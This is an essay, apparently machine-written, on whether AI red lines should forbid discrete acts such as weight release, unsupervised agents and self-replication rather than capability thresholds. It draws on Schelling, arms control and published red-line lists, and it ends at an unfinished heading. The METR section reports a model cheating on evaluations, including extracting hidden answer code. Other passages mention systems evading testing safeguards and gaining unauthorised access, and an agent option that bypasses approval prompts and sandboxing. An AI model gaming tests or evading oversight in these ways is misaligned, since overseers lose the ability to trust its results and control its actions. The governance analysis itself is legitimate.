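# Acts rather than capability levels as bright lines for AI

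## Why people look for a line in AI development that both sides can see

A bright line is a limit so clear that anyone can tell whether an act crosses it. People in AI governance use the phrase when they ask how rivals could restrain the technology when they don't trust each other and no court or police force has authority over them. The rivals are usually the United States and China, or the few companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

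Such a limit can apply to how capable an AI system is or to what people do with it, such as publishing it for anyone to download or letting it spend money unsupervised. The argument for limiting acts starts from the objection that capability rises gradually, with no obvious place to stop. This objection is easiest to understand alongside older work on how enemies manage to hold back at all.

### Agreements with no enforcer

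Two rivals may each prefer that both hold back rather than both race, because racing is expensive and tempts them to skimp on safety. But each has reason to fear holding back while the other secretly carries on. A self-enforcing agreement is one that both keep anyway, because each would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

Whether an agreement on mutual restraint holds depends on how quickly each side can tell that the other has broken it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each side gets 3 points for a year in which both hold back and 1 point for a year in which both race. If one side races in secret while the other holds back, it gets 5 points that year and the other side gets 0. Once the other side notices, it races too. Over ten years, a side gets 30 points if both keep the agreement. A side that cheats from the start gets 14 if the other notices after one year (5, then nine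 years at 1) and 34 if the other notices after six. Cheating therefore earns more than keeping the agreement only if it goes unnoticed for more than five years.

For the threat of renewed racing to deter cheating, both sides have to agree on what counts as breaking the limit. If the limit is vague, a cheat can argue that it is still complying, and a party that meant to comply may face retaliation for something it believed the agreement allowed. The threat also works only if the side that was cheated can still catch up. If a short lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the threat would not deter anyone, and even a clear limit would not hold by itself.

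Arms control treaties often use inspection to address the fear of cheating, but inspection is awkward for AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines a race between the United States and China towards a system that matches people across most important tasks. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long period when neither state knows how far the other has got, while Miles Brundage worries more about the speed of the race itself. On either view, a limit that an outsider could check without seeing much would be worth having.

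### Focal points and firebreaks

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied how people reach an understanding when they cannot negotiate properly. He asked an informal sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York on a known date, if the two had not arranged a place or hour and could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Noon works because each person expects the other to think of it and to expect the same in return, even though it is no better an hour for a meeting than 11:40. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

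In the puzzle closest to arms control, two opposing commanders each had to choose a line for their troops on the same map, again without talking. Each wanted as much ground as he could get, but if the lines overlapped or left a gap, the troops would fight and both sides would lose. Twenty-eight respondents drew their line along the river, and the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. There were so many possible lines away from the river that two commanders were unlikely to choose the same one.

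Schelling thought much the same held even when the parties could talk. A bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there. If he retreats to 49, the other side will assume he will keep retreating.

Poison gas is his clearest military example. "Some gas", he wrote, raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". One can imagine rules that permit gas only to defenders, or only against soldiers, or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer to one side or the other. But neither side could count on the other to arrive at the same rule, and one failure to match might have spoiled the chance of any limit at all. Schelling returned to the example in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the passages that appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between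 adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts, he denies that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical warfare, explains the restraint by itself. The Protocol offered a rule that each side could keep for as long as the other did. (His flat statement that nobody used gas in the Second World War is too sweeping. Japan used it in China, which had little means of replying in kind, and that rather supports his point about reciprocity.)

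Schelling concluded from cases like these that such unwritten limits "have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous", partly because violations are then easier to spot. More importantly, in his view, crossing the limit has to be dramatic enough that both sides know they have left the old rule behind and may not find another.

Nuclear weapons are a leading example of such a line. Schelling (2005) noted in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that no nuclear weapon had been exploded in war for six decades, and none has been since. Destructive power alone cannot explain this, because by the end of the Eisenhower administration designers could make nuclear devices with smaller yields than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners saw no reason to treat these small weapons as special. Their opponents argued that once any nuclear weapon had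 been used in combat, there would be no natural stopping place short of the largest. They spoke of a firebreak, after the bare strip of land that keeps a forest fire from spreading. Here it means a recognised gap between permitted and forbidden conduct, which makes it easier to stop there than anywhere else. The same people opposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon that would kill by radiation with comparatively little blast, because armies would find it so tempting to use.

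None of this happened automatically. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wanted to break down what he called a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and Schelling warned that someone who finds an all-or-none threshold inconvenient can often undermine it. The strategist Bernard Brodie objected on principle. In a memorandum on escalation and the nuclear option, he complained that firebreak theorists watched the barrier and neglected what the enemy intended. He also thought tactical use of nuclear weapons at least as likely to check a war as to widen it. Nobody has tested that view, but his complaint about neglecting intentions also applies to AI. Rivals who watch only a line will sometimes react to a harmless crossing and miss a dangerous build-up on the permitted side.

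### Capability rises without an obvious step

The natural candidate for a line in AI that both sides could see, as they can see the river, is some level of ability, so the shape of the ability curve matters.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put the recent rise in the best score at about 15 points a year; its September 2026 figure was 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Using data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but the faster rise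 was still gradual.

Schelling proposed a test for limits on nuclear weapons. Several people each write down a limit separately, and they win a prize if all their answers match. He predicted that only simple, qualitative limits would match. Two governments that tried this with the Epoch index might conceivably both write down 200 because it is a round number, but they would have trouble explaining to anyone, including their own developers, why 199 was tolerable.

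METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, records how consistently it finishes each one, and calculates the task length at which its success rate falls to half. An eleven-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as the time the model runs.

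*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, estimates that horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. Estimates for individual models have wide error bars even in ordinary cases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a treaty had set the limit at four hours, nobody could have been certain whether that model exceeded it.

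Then came GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. By cheating, METR means that a model exploits bugs in the test environment or adopts strategies that the task forbids. Sol did this at a higher rate than any public model that METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon turned out to depend almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

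| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. At a doubling every four months, the uncertainty between 11.3 and 270 hours amounts to about a year and a half of progress. More careful testing would not settle all of it, because people also disagree about what the test is for. Someone who wants to know how much honest programming Sol can do has good reason to count the cheating as failure, but a rival state that worries about hacking might care a good deal about a model's ability to get round the rules of its test.

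METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though it reports no interference with its conclusions. An official in Beijing would still have grounds to discount the result, as would an official in Washington considering a Chinese evaluation conducted on similar terms.

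Michael Mazarr expects AI progress to remain gradual. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, he argues that AI far beyond human ability will emerge through many small steps, and unevenly across fields. He is responding to a proposal that states should threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it wins the race. He objects partly because there would be no obvious threshold at which to attack. He finds gradual progress reassuring, since no single moment would let one country seize control of everything. Gradual progress may well calm leaders as he hopes, but it also leaves them without a conspicuous point at which to agree to stop.

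Scores on single benchmarks do jump, however. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, put the best AI score at 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. This looks a lot like the kind of step that two rivals might want to use as a line.

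A diplomat looking in March for a place to stop could have proposed 10% or 50%, but either would have had the same problem as "some gas". Parity with people is a better proposal, since it is the only point on the scale that differs in kind from its neighbours. But whether Astra had come close to parity depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same September day, ARC Prize also tested Astra with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Astra scored 99.9% on that harness, almost human parity, though it fell well short on the other.

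Even with better tests, an honest party can go over a capability line by accident. A company finds out what a system scores only after training it, so nobody there decides to score 62.7%. ARC Prize, for example, could run the test only after OpenAI had built the model.

### Thresholds and acts

Companies still draw such lines using capability thresholds, which are limits defined by how well a system performs, usually on tests. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it. A threshold like this can work tolerably well within one company, where somebody has the authority to make a judgement call, but two rivals have nobody with that authority over both of them.

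A compute threshold is a limit defined by the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large amounts of computing need chips and electricity, so outsiders at least have something physical to look for. Compute is a continuous quantity, but Schelling's puzzles give some reason to think people could still settle on a number. When he asked 41 people to try to name the same sum of money, all but three chose a power of ten. A cap at 10^26 FLOP might attract agreement where a cap at 7 × 10^25 would not. But what the cap means in practice would probably change over time, since better training methods extract more capability from the same compute.

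The remaining option is to look for something closer to "no gas", an act that somebody either did or did not do. Such an act usually has a decision behind it, which reduces the problem of honest accidents. Four candidates come up repeatedly, and versions of some of them already appear in published lists of red lines, though critics dispute how discrete they really are:

- Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.
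- Giving an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions through tools such as a browser or a payment account, access to the internet or to money with nobody supervising.
- Letting an AI system make a working copy of itself without human help or approval.
- Taking humans out of a decision that a person previously had to approve, such as whether to fire a weapon.

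## What published AI red lines prohibit

A red line is a prohibition that its proposers think should have no exceptions. Three well-known lists of red lines for AI from 2024 and 2025 all include self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself unaided. But the lists word the prohibition differently. Under one wording, a company breaks the rule as soon as it has trained a certain kind of model, while under another, no one breaks it until a copy is running.

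### Four versions of the same rule

A rule about AI can forbid an ability (the system could do X), a behaviour (the system did X), a human decision (someone permitted or ordered X) or a use (someone employed the system for X). The following invented case includes all four. A company finishes training a model in January. In February its testers discover that the model can copy itself to another machine without help. In March an engineer gives the model access to its own weights and a cloud computing account, and turns off the requirement that a person approve each new server. In April the model starts a copy of itself that nobody asked for. In May a fraudster pays for access to the model and has it spread copies of itself across hacked computers to send scam messages.

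| What the rule forbids | Who breaks it | When | What an accuser has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: building a system that could copy itself unaided | The company | January, though nobody knows until February | That the model would succeed if it tried |
| Human decision: letting a system copy itself without approval | The engineer, and the company behind him | March, even if no copy ever appears | That someone granted the access |
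| Behaviour: a system copying itself without approval | The model, so a person or company has to answer for it | April | That a second copy ran, and that no person approved it |
| Use: employing a self-copying system for fraud | The fraudster | May | That the copying happened, and that it served the fraud |

The ability rule has the same problems as any capability threshold. The company can break it without knowing. One successful test proves that the ability is there, but a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The behaviour rule avoids these problems, since a copy either ran or didn't. But nobody chose the April copy, so the problem of honest accidents comes back, and an AI system can't sign an agreement or pay a fine. The behaviour rule also lets off a reckless human, because the model wouldn't have broken it if the engineer had approved every copy in advance.

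Between two rivals, the decision rule comes closest to Schelling's "no gas". A government can order its companies not to grant certain kinds of access, and a company that obeys knows it has obeyed. The drawback is that the evidence of compliance is usually in the company's own records.

### The Beijing statement and the World Economic Forum's list

The earliest of the three lists comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. A group that included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

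Three of its five lines use the word "able". One rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The other two rule out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses, or that can consistently mislead their designers and regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. The line on weapons also concerns ability, though here the ability belongs to people: no system should substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction. (It continues "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention", and the grammar leaves open whether the violator would be the actor or the AI system, which could hardly be a party to either treaty.)

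Of the five red lines, only the one on power seeking forbids conduct. Under it, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". It is also the vaguest of the five. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, asks whether the line would cover giving a user a persuasive answer or gathering more computing power for a harmless task. The post suggests narrowing the definition to actions that leave the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but people would then have to argue about what "substantially" means. A rule that forbids an act can therefore be as much a matter of degree as one that forbids an ability.

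The same post treats self-replication as easier to define, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That seems right for copying but wrong for self-improvement, which the Beijing scientists put in the same sentence. At a later expert meeting, reported in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants pointed out that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. They added that this happens along a continuum, so any limit would look arbitrary.

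"Able" is also ambiguous. A model might know how to copy itself but run on a machine from which it can't send anything out. If that model counts as able to replicate, companies would be barred from building it. If it doesn't, they would only have to keep it contained. The Beijing scientists did not choose between these readings, but they did put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. FAR.AI, the research group behind the meeting, announced the result in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The announcement described a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, improve, seek power or deceive, which turned even power seeking into an ability.

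The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which nine members of its council on the future of AI wrote in March 2025, comes much closer to a list of acts. The council members, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, separate unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which are things AI systems must not do even to satisfy a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy through other people's webcams, even if that would help its user. The council members expect the law to handle uses mostly by punishing offenders afterwards. Rules on behaviour could also include design requirements that a system must meet before release.

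All nine examples are behaviours: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking people, impersonating a human, defaming real people, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information, and discrimination. The rule on self-replication is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". In the invented case, nobody breaks this rule until April.

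The council members also propose three tests for a good red line. Clarity means the behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation does severe harm and plainly breaks social norms. Universality means the line applies across contexts, places and times. They admit some of their examples fail these tests. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends, while defamation law and the groups protected by discrimination law vary between countries. One could add the ban on physical attacks, which they qualify with a possible exception for authorised military systems that comply with the laws of war. That exception may be sensible, but it would permit attacks by the systems that rival states would worry about most.

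Clarity and universality are close to what Schelling wanted from a limit, but he didn't require that crossing it be obviously unacceptable. In his map puzzle, the two commanders only needed to expect each other to stop at the river; neither had to think crossing it was wrong. Self-replication is probably the least obviously unacceptable of the red lines, since a copy hurts nobody simply by existing. The council members object to it because it undermines human control and can amplify other harms.

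They also want a red line to be difficult to comply with, in the sense that a simple filter on a system's outputs would not be enough. They hope this will push companies towards safer engineering. But rivals who want to avoid a race would be better served by a limit that is easy to keep, as long as each can see that the other is keeping it.

If a regulator wants assurance before release, a ban on behaviour starts to turn into a ban on ability. The post on the OECD's site illustrates this with surveillance. A ban on the use forbids people to employ a system for surveillance but leaves it technically capable of it. A ban on the behaviour, according to the post, requires developers to make the system "unable" to conduct public surveillance, even when someone tries to trick it. The post says that the developers of today's language models probably cannot prove this, and that they should redesign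 their systems until they can.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations had signed it. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but the call does not list any. The organisers give examples in an accompanying Q&A, which they revised in 2026, and say there that the campaign does not endorse any particular one.

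The organisers sort their examples into uses and behaviours, as the World Economic Forum's council members did, but they define behaviours by ability, as "what the AI systems can do". They list self-replication as a behaviour, yet their wording would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. A company would break this rule by developing and deploying such a system, even if the system never copied itself.

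This misclassification matters because a diplomat might accept the line believing it forbids an act, then discover that enforcing it means testing models and arguing about the results. The organisers also cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of red lines on behaviour already in operation, but those policies rely on capability thresholds.

Other examples combine the categories more usefully. Under behaviours, the organisers would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Release is an act that somebody decides on, but the ban applies only to systems above some level of ability. Under uses, they would prohibit giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the American and Chinese leaders have already accepted. Handing over this authority is a human decision, which somebody could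 make long before any system was used to launch anything.

Decisions of this kind are fairly rare in the published lists. Another comes from the expert meeting mentioned above, the closed session on red lines at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Some of its 76 participants favoured denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them, and keeping them away from large financial and cloud computing services. The rule would bind the people who grant access. One objection raised at the session was that a capable model might exploit a back door or persuade a person to act on its behalf. The Future Society reports that these ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

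| Source | Wording | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | No system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without approval | Ability |
| IDAIS, 2024 | No system should "take actions" to unduly increase its power | Behaviour |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves" | Behaviour |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2026 version | No developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating" without authorisation | Ability |
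| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2026 version | No "delegation of nuclear launch authority" to AI | Human decision |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2026 version | No AI for "social scoring and mass surveillance" | Use |
| The Future Society, 2026 | No direct access for advanced models to the hardware that hosts them | Human decision |

### What experts and lawmakers have in mind

Experts often assume that red lines concern what a model can do. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define red lines as thresholds based on model capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. As an example, they reprint the five Beijing lines, including the one about taking actions.

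Of 379 experts invited, 166 answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Having red lines scored 1.01 on average, slightly below capability thresholds at 1.13, which the survey tied to adequate safeguards. Respondents agreed more strongly that a developer that crosses a red line should tell its board (1.38), an independent public body (1.35) and the government (1.26), and should pause development and deployment until the system is back within the limit (1.27).

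Respondents agreed most strongly (1.56) that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. They also agreed (1.21) that the weaknesses of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate. These answers could support an argument for limits on acts, but they don't show whether the experts would accept it, because the survey defined red lines as capabilities and offered no act-based alternative. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking about thresholds may have led respondents to see them as desirable.

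Lawmakers have mostly taken a different approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, working paper, August 2026) covers jurisdictions that influence AI policy but host no developer of the most capable models, including the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance, took each provision from its original text, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills relevant to general-purpose AI.

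In these they counted 127 prohibitions and sorted them by target:

| Target | Prohibitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use: a particular application, whatever the system can do | 90 | 71% |
| Capability: what a system can do, whatever people use it for | 24 | 19% |
| Outcome: a harmful result, whatever anyone intended | 13 | 10% |

The researchers considered sorting by behaviours and uses, as the campaigners do. They rejected this because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so nearly everything would have been in the same category. Their own scheme has no separate category for human decisions, so the counts can't show how common decision rules are.

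About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. Many of the rest are recommendations, and some are in bills that have not passed. Prohibitions are most common where legislators could build on existing criminal or online safety law. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with the international debate, which they describe as largely about capabilities. None of the prohibitions they found specifies a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

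Jurisdictions set different rules for the same danger. For loss of control over AI, for example, ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the European Union's code of practice bars developers from proceeding in certain circumstances.

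More than half of the prohibitions (56%) do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the rest, only 14% identify a monitor other than the regulated party, or about eight of all 127 prohibitions. Absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, include a means of detection less often than conditional ones do, and 27 of the 39 have none.

The study leaves out the United States and China, and everything to do with defence and national security, so it provides little evidence of what the main rivals would accept from each other. One of its contributors also works at The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call. A government would understandably prefer to ban uses at home, where its police and courts can punish offenders afterwards. But a rival state would have to trust those police and courts, and would learn of a violation only once someone had misused the system.

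### The end-2026 goal

The Global Call's deadline for an international agreement on red lines is the end of 2026. By early October, no government had announced one. It is also unclear what would meet the goal. The signatories asked for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but the organisers' suggested timetable ends with either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a ministerial statement that opens them. Neither would create an enforceable limit by December.

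The closest recent development is a joint statement of 21 September 2026, posted on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, from twenty countries and the European Commission, include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

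The leaders cite recent behaviour as the reason for their concern, saying that AI systems have got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. But their trigger is based on ability, and they do not specify which abilities or what level. This vagueness does less damage than it would in a prohibition, because crossing the threshold would lead only to a meeting, and a false alarm would mean only an unnecessary one. The published statement has no signature from the United States or China, where companies build most of the systems in question.

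## Whether a yes-or-no act gives the gap that capability lacks

Several of the published red lines turn out to limit abilities, even where campaigners describe them as limits on behaviour. People who would rather limit acts can put their case as a short argument:

1. Without an enforcer, rivals can hold back only at a line that each would pick out without asking the other.
2. A smoothly rising curve of ability has no such line on it.
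3. Some acts either happen or don't.
4. So rivals should draw their lines at acts.

The claim about rivals is too strong, because governments that can talk don't have to guess each other's choice. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union came to limit each other to a single missile defence site with 100 interceptors, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* recounts. Two strategists who couldn't confer probably wouldn't both have chosen that limit, and no court could enforce it. The treaty still lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, partly because each side could count the other's launchers from space. A line that both sides would pick independently matters most when nobody has negotiated a limit, or when a negotiated limit is breaking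 down and the parties need somewhere else to stop.

Round numbers and human-level performance do stand out on a scale of ability, but the same model can score above or below them depending on how someone runs the test.

Some acts clearly either happen or don't. The argument for using acts as bright lines also assumes, without saying so, that the acts that matter for AI are of this kind and that rivals will see them as places to stop. Most of the dispute is about these two assumptions.

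A more basic objection is that acts are the wrong thing to limit. Von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed properties that might make an AI system dangerous, such as the breadth of its abilities and its awareness of its own place in the world. He deliberately left out internet access. He argued that if a system would be dangerous once connected, people should treat it as dangerous beforehand, because someone could connect it without changing anything inside it.

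Another forum member replied that dynamite has its full explosive power when it leaves the factory, while a system that keeps learning may become dangerous through its contact with the world. That makes connection a real step for systems that keep learning, but less so for a model whose training has finished. In either case, on von Wendt's view, rivals would still have to agree on the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous, and he expected grey areas there.

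### Acts come in degrees too

"Unsupervised" sounds like a yes-or-no word. To see how far it is one, suppose that a company uses an AI agent to pay 400 invoices a day, and that a clerk is responsible for the payments. The company could arrange the work in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Does a person approve a payment before it goes out? | Can a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk checks and approves each payment | Yes | Yes |
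| The clerk approves the day's payments as one list | Yes, in bulk | Yes |
| The clerk approves payments above $1,000, and the agent makes the rest at once | Only the large ones | Only the large ones |
| The agent schedules every payment, and the clerk has an hour to cancel | No | Yes, for an hour |
| A second AI model holds back odd payments for the clerk to look at | Only the odd ones | Only the odd ones |
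| The clerk reads one payment in twenty the next day | No | No |
| The agent keeps a log that nobody opens | No | No |

Under one definition, supervision ends when the first small payment goes out without approval. Under another, it ends when nobody can stop a payment in time, so an hour to cancel would be acceptable but next-day reading would not. A more lenient regulator might accept any human review, however limited or late. Each definition is defensible and gives a yes-or-no answer, so two governments working separately could easily choose different ones. The $1,000 limit also brings back the kind of number that limits on acts were supposed to avoid.

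Even the strictest arrangement can weaken without anyone changing the rules. A clerk who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the number grows to 4,000 a day and the company doesn't hire anyone, she has about seven seconds for each. She still approves every payment, and the company still has a record of each approval.

Schelling's "no gas" suggests a reply, since it put the limit at zero, where degrees don't matter. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a rule that a person must approve every action before the agent takes it. This doesn't solve the problem of the seven-second approval, but the rule is clear and two governments might well both think of it. However, the industry has for some time let agents act without approval for each action.

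### Acts that people already do every day

An AI agent that books a flight without asking anyone breaks no long record of restraint, whereas exploding a nuclear weapon in war would end more than eighty years of non-use, and every government would know that the restraint had failed.

Manheim (2026), in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, makes this complaint about red lines in general. Early proposals, he writes, treated independent action online as plainly out of bounds, but companies now sell it and document how to set it up. He quotes one coding agent's instructions, which include an option, officially nicknamed "yolo" ("you only live once"), to bypass both the approval prompts and the sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what the agent can touch.

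Switching on that option is about as discrete as an act can be. A particular person does it at a particular moment, and from then on the software either asks for approval or doesn't. But if a great many programmers do it on an ordinary working day, a rival government can't learn from one more instance whether the other side has changed its policy. A routine act can't be the dramatic crossing that Schelling wanted, however sharply someone defines it.

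Von Wendt replied in the comments that past failures don't make red lines pointless. He compared Manheim's position to calling criminal law unnecessary because someone has committed a murder. Manheim said he supported red lines with force behind them, but that each line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. Manheim's argument is more convincing where rivals have no enforcer. Criminal law survives murders because the police keep arresting murderers. An unwritten limit between two states rests mostly on their record of keeping it, and no such record exists for unsupervised agents.

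Rivals could get round the problem by narrowing the act until it is rare. For example, they could allow AI systems to control ordinary payment accounts but not a central bank's reserves. Giving an AI system control of those reserves would still be a shock. But pension funds, payment processors and large trading firms fall between a shopping account and a central bank, and some of them have already automated much of their business. The narrower rule therefore needs a threshold, such as a sum of money or a list of institutions. Negotiators can attach such a list to a treaty, but rivals who are only guessing at each other's intentions would probably struggle to settle on the same one.

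### A clear act can still be an arbitrary one

A rule against releasing AI models on Tuesdays would be discrete and easy to check, and violations would be rare because companies could easily keep to it. Yet nobody would take a Tuesday release as a sign that restraint had collapsed, because nobody thinks of Tuesday as the place to stop. Whether an AI act stands out as the river did in Schelling's map puzzle depends on what people in Washington and Beijing expect of each other. The way to find out is to ask them, preferably separately.

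All three of the well-known lists of red lines include self-replication, which is some evidence in its favour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people who wrote the later lists could read the earlier ones. Manheim notes that arguments about whether AI systems have already replicated themselves tend to become arguments about what counts as replication.

In 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, argued with a critic on LessWrong about whether the campaign's red lines were lines at all. Segerie addresses the critic as "habryka", the username of Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Habryka complained that the campaign's examples had no clear trigger. He invented some red lines that he considered terrible, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population,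 and said he couldn't see how the campaign's own examples differed in kind. On self-replication, he wrote that models keep getting better at the relevant benchmarks and that he didn't see "any particular schelling threshold".

His objection applies to the ability to replicate, which improves by degrees. The campaign's example forbids systems "capable of replicating", so he was right about that wording. His objection is weaker against a rule that forbids making an unapproved copy, though people can still argue about what counts as one.

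Segerie conceded that red lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area. But if no natural threshold exists, he argued, people should get together and create one. He gave the nuclear and aerospace industries as examples, where he said the accepted limit is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Someone could have added a zero or removed one, and he wouldn't have cared, as long as there was a threshold. (His figure is loose. It matches a common target for serious damage to a reactor core, while aircraft designers work to something nearer one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Both are at least powers of ten, the sort of number that Schelling's respondents favoured.)

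The aviation example leaves out the regulator. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't have to guess what risk its competitors will tolerate, because an authority publishes the acceptable risk, reviews the manufacturer's calculations and can refuse to let the aircraft fly. No such authority governs rival states. Segerie's answer therefore mostly fails for tacit restraint, where nobody has agreed to anything. A threshold that could just as easily have had another zero is no better as a tacit limit than the scattered lines that Schelling's respondents drew away from the river.

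His answer works much better for a negotiated treaty. The limit of 100 interceptors was almost as arbitrary as a one in 10,000 risk, but it served its purpose once both governments had signed. However, the governments could count interceptors. Estimates of aviation risk draw on decades of flights and component failures, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Segerie suggested that a technical body could work out the details and revise them as the science advances. That seems sensible for parties who have accepted the body's authority, but it would be less useful to a government outside the agreement, which would have to keep up with changes to the line.

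Segerie also explained why the Call itself named no lines. He wrote that even people on the core team were too unsure about the wording, and he thought some of the drafts would have done more harm than good. Their task was harder than the one Schelling set his respondents, because they were looking for the best rule, not just trying to match each other's answers. But they shared a purpose and could talk whenever they liked, so their difficulty still suggests that no wording was obvious.

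Besides guessing or negotiating, one side can announce a line, keep to it, and hope that others follow. The announcement can draw attention to a limit that few people had thought of as special.

### From banning anti-satellite weapons to banning a test

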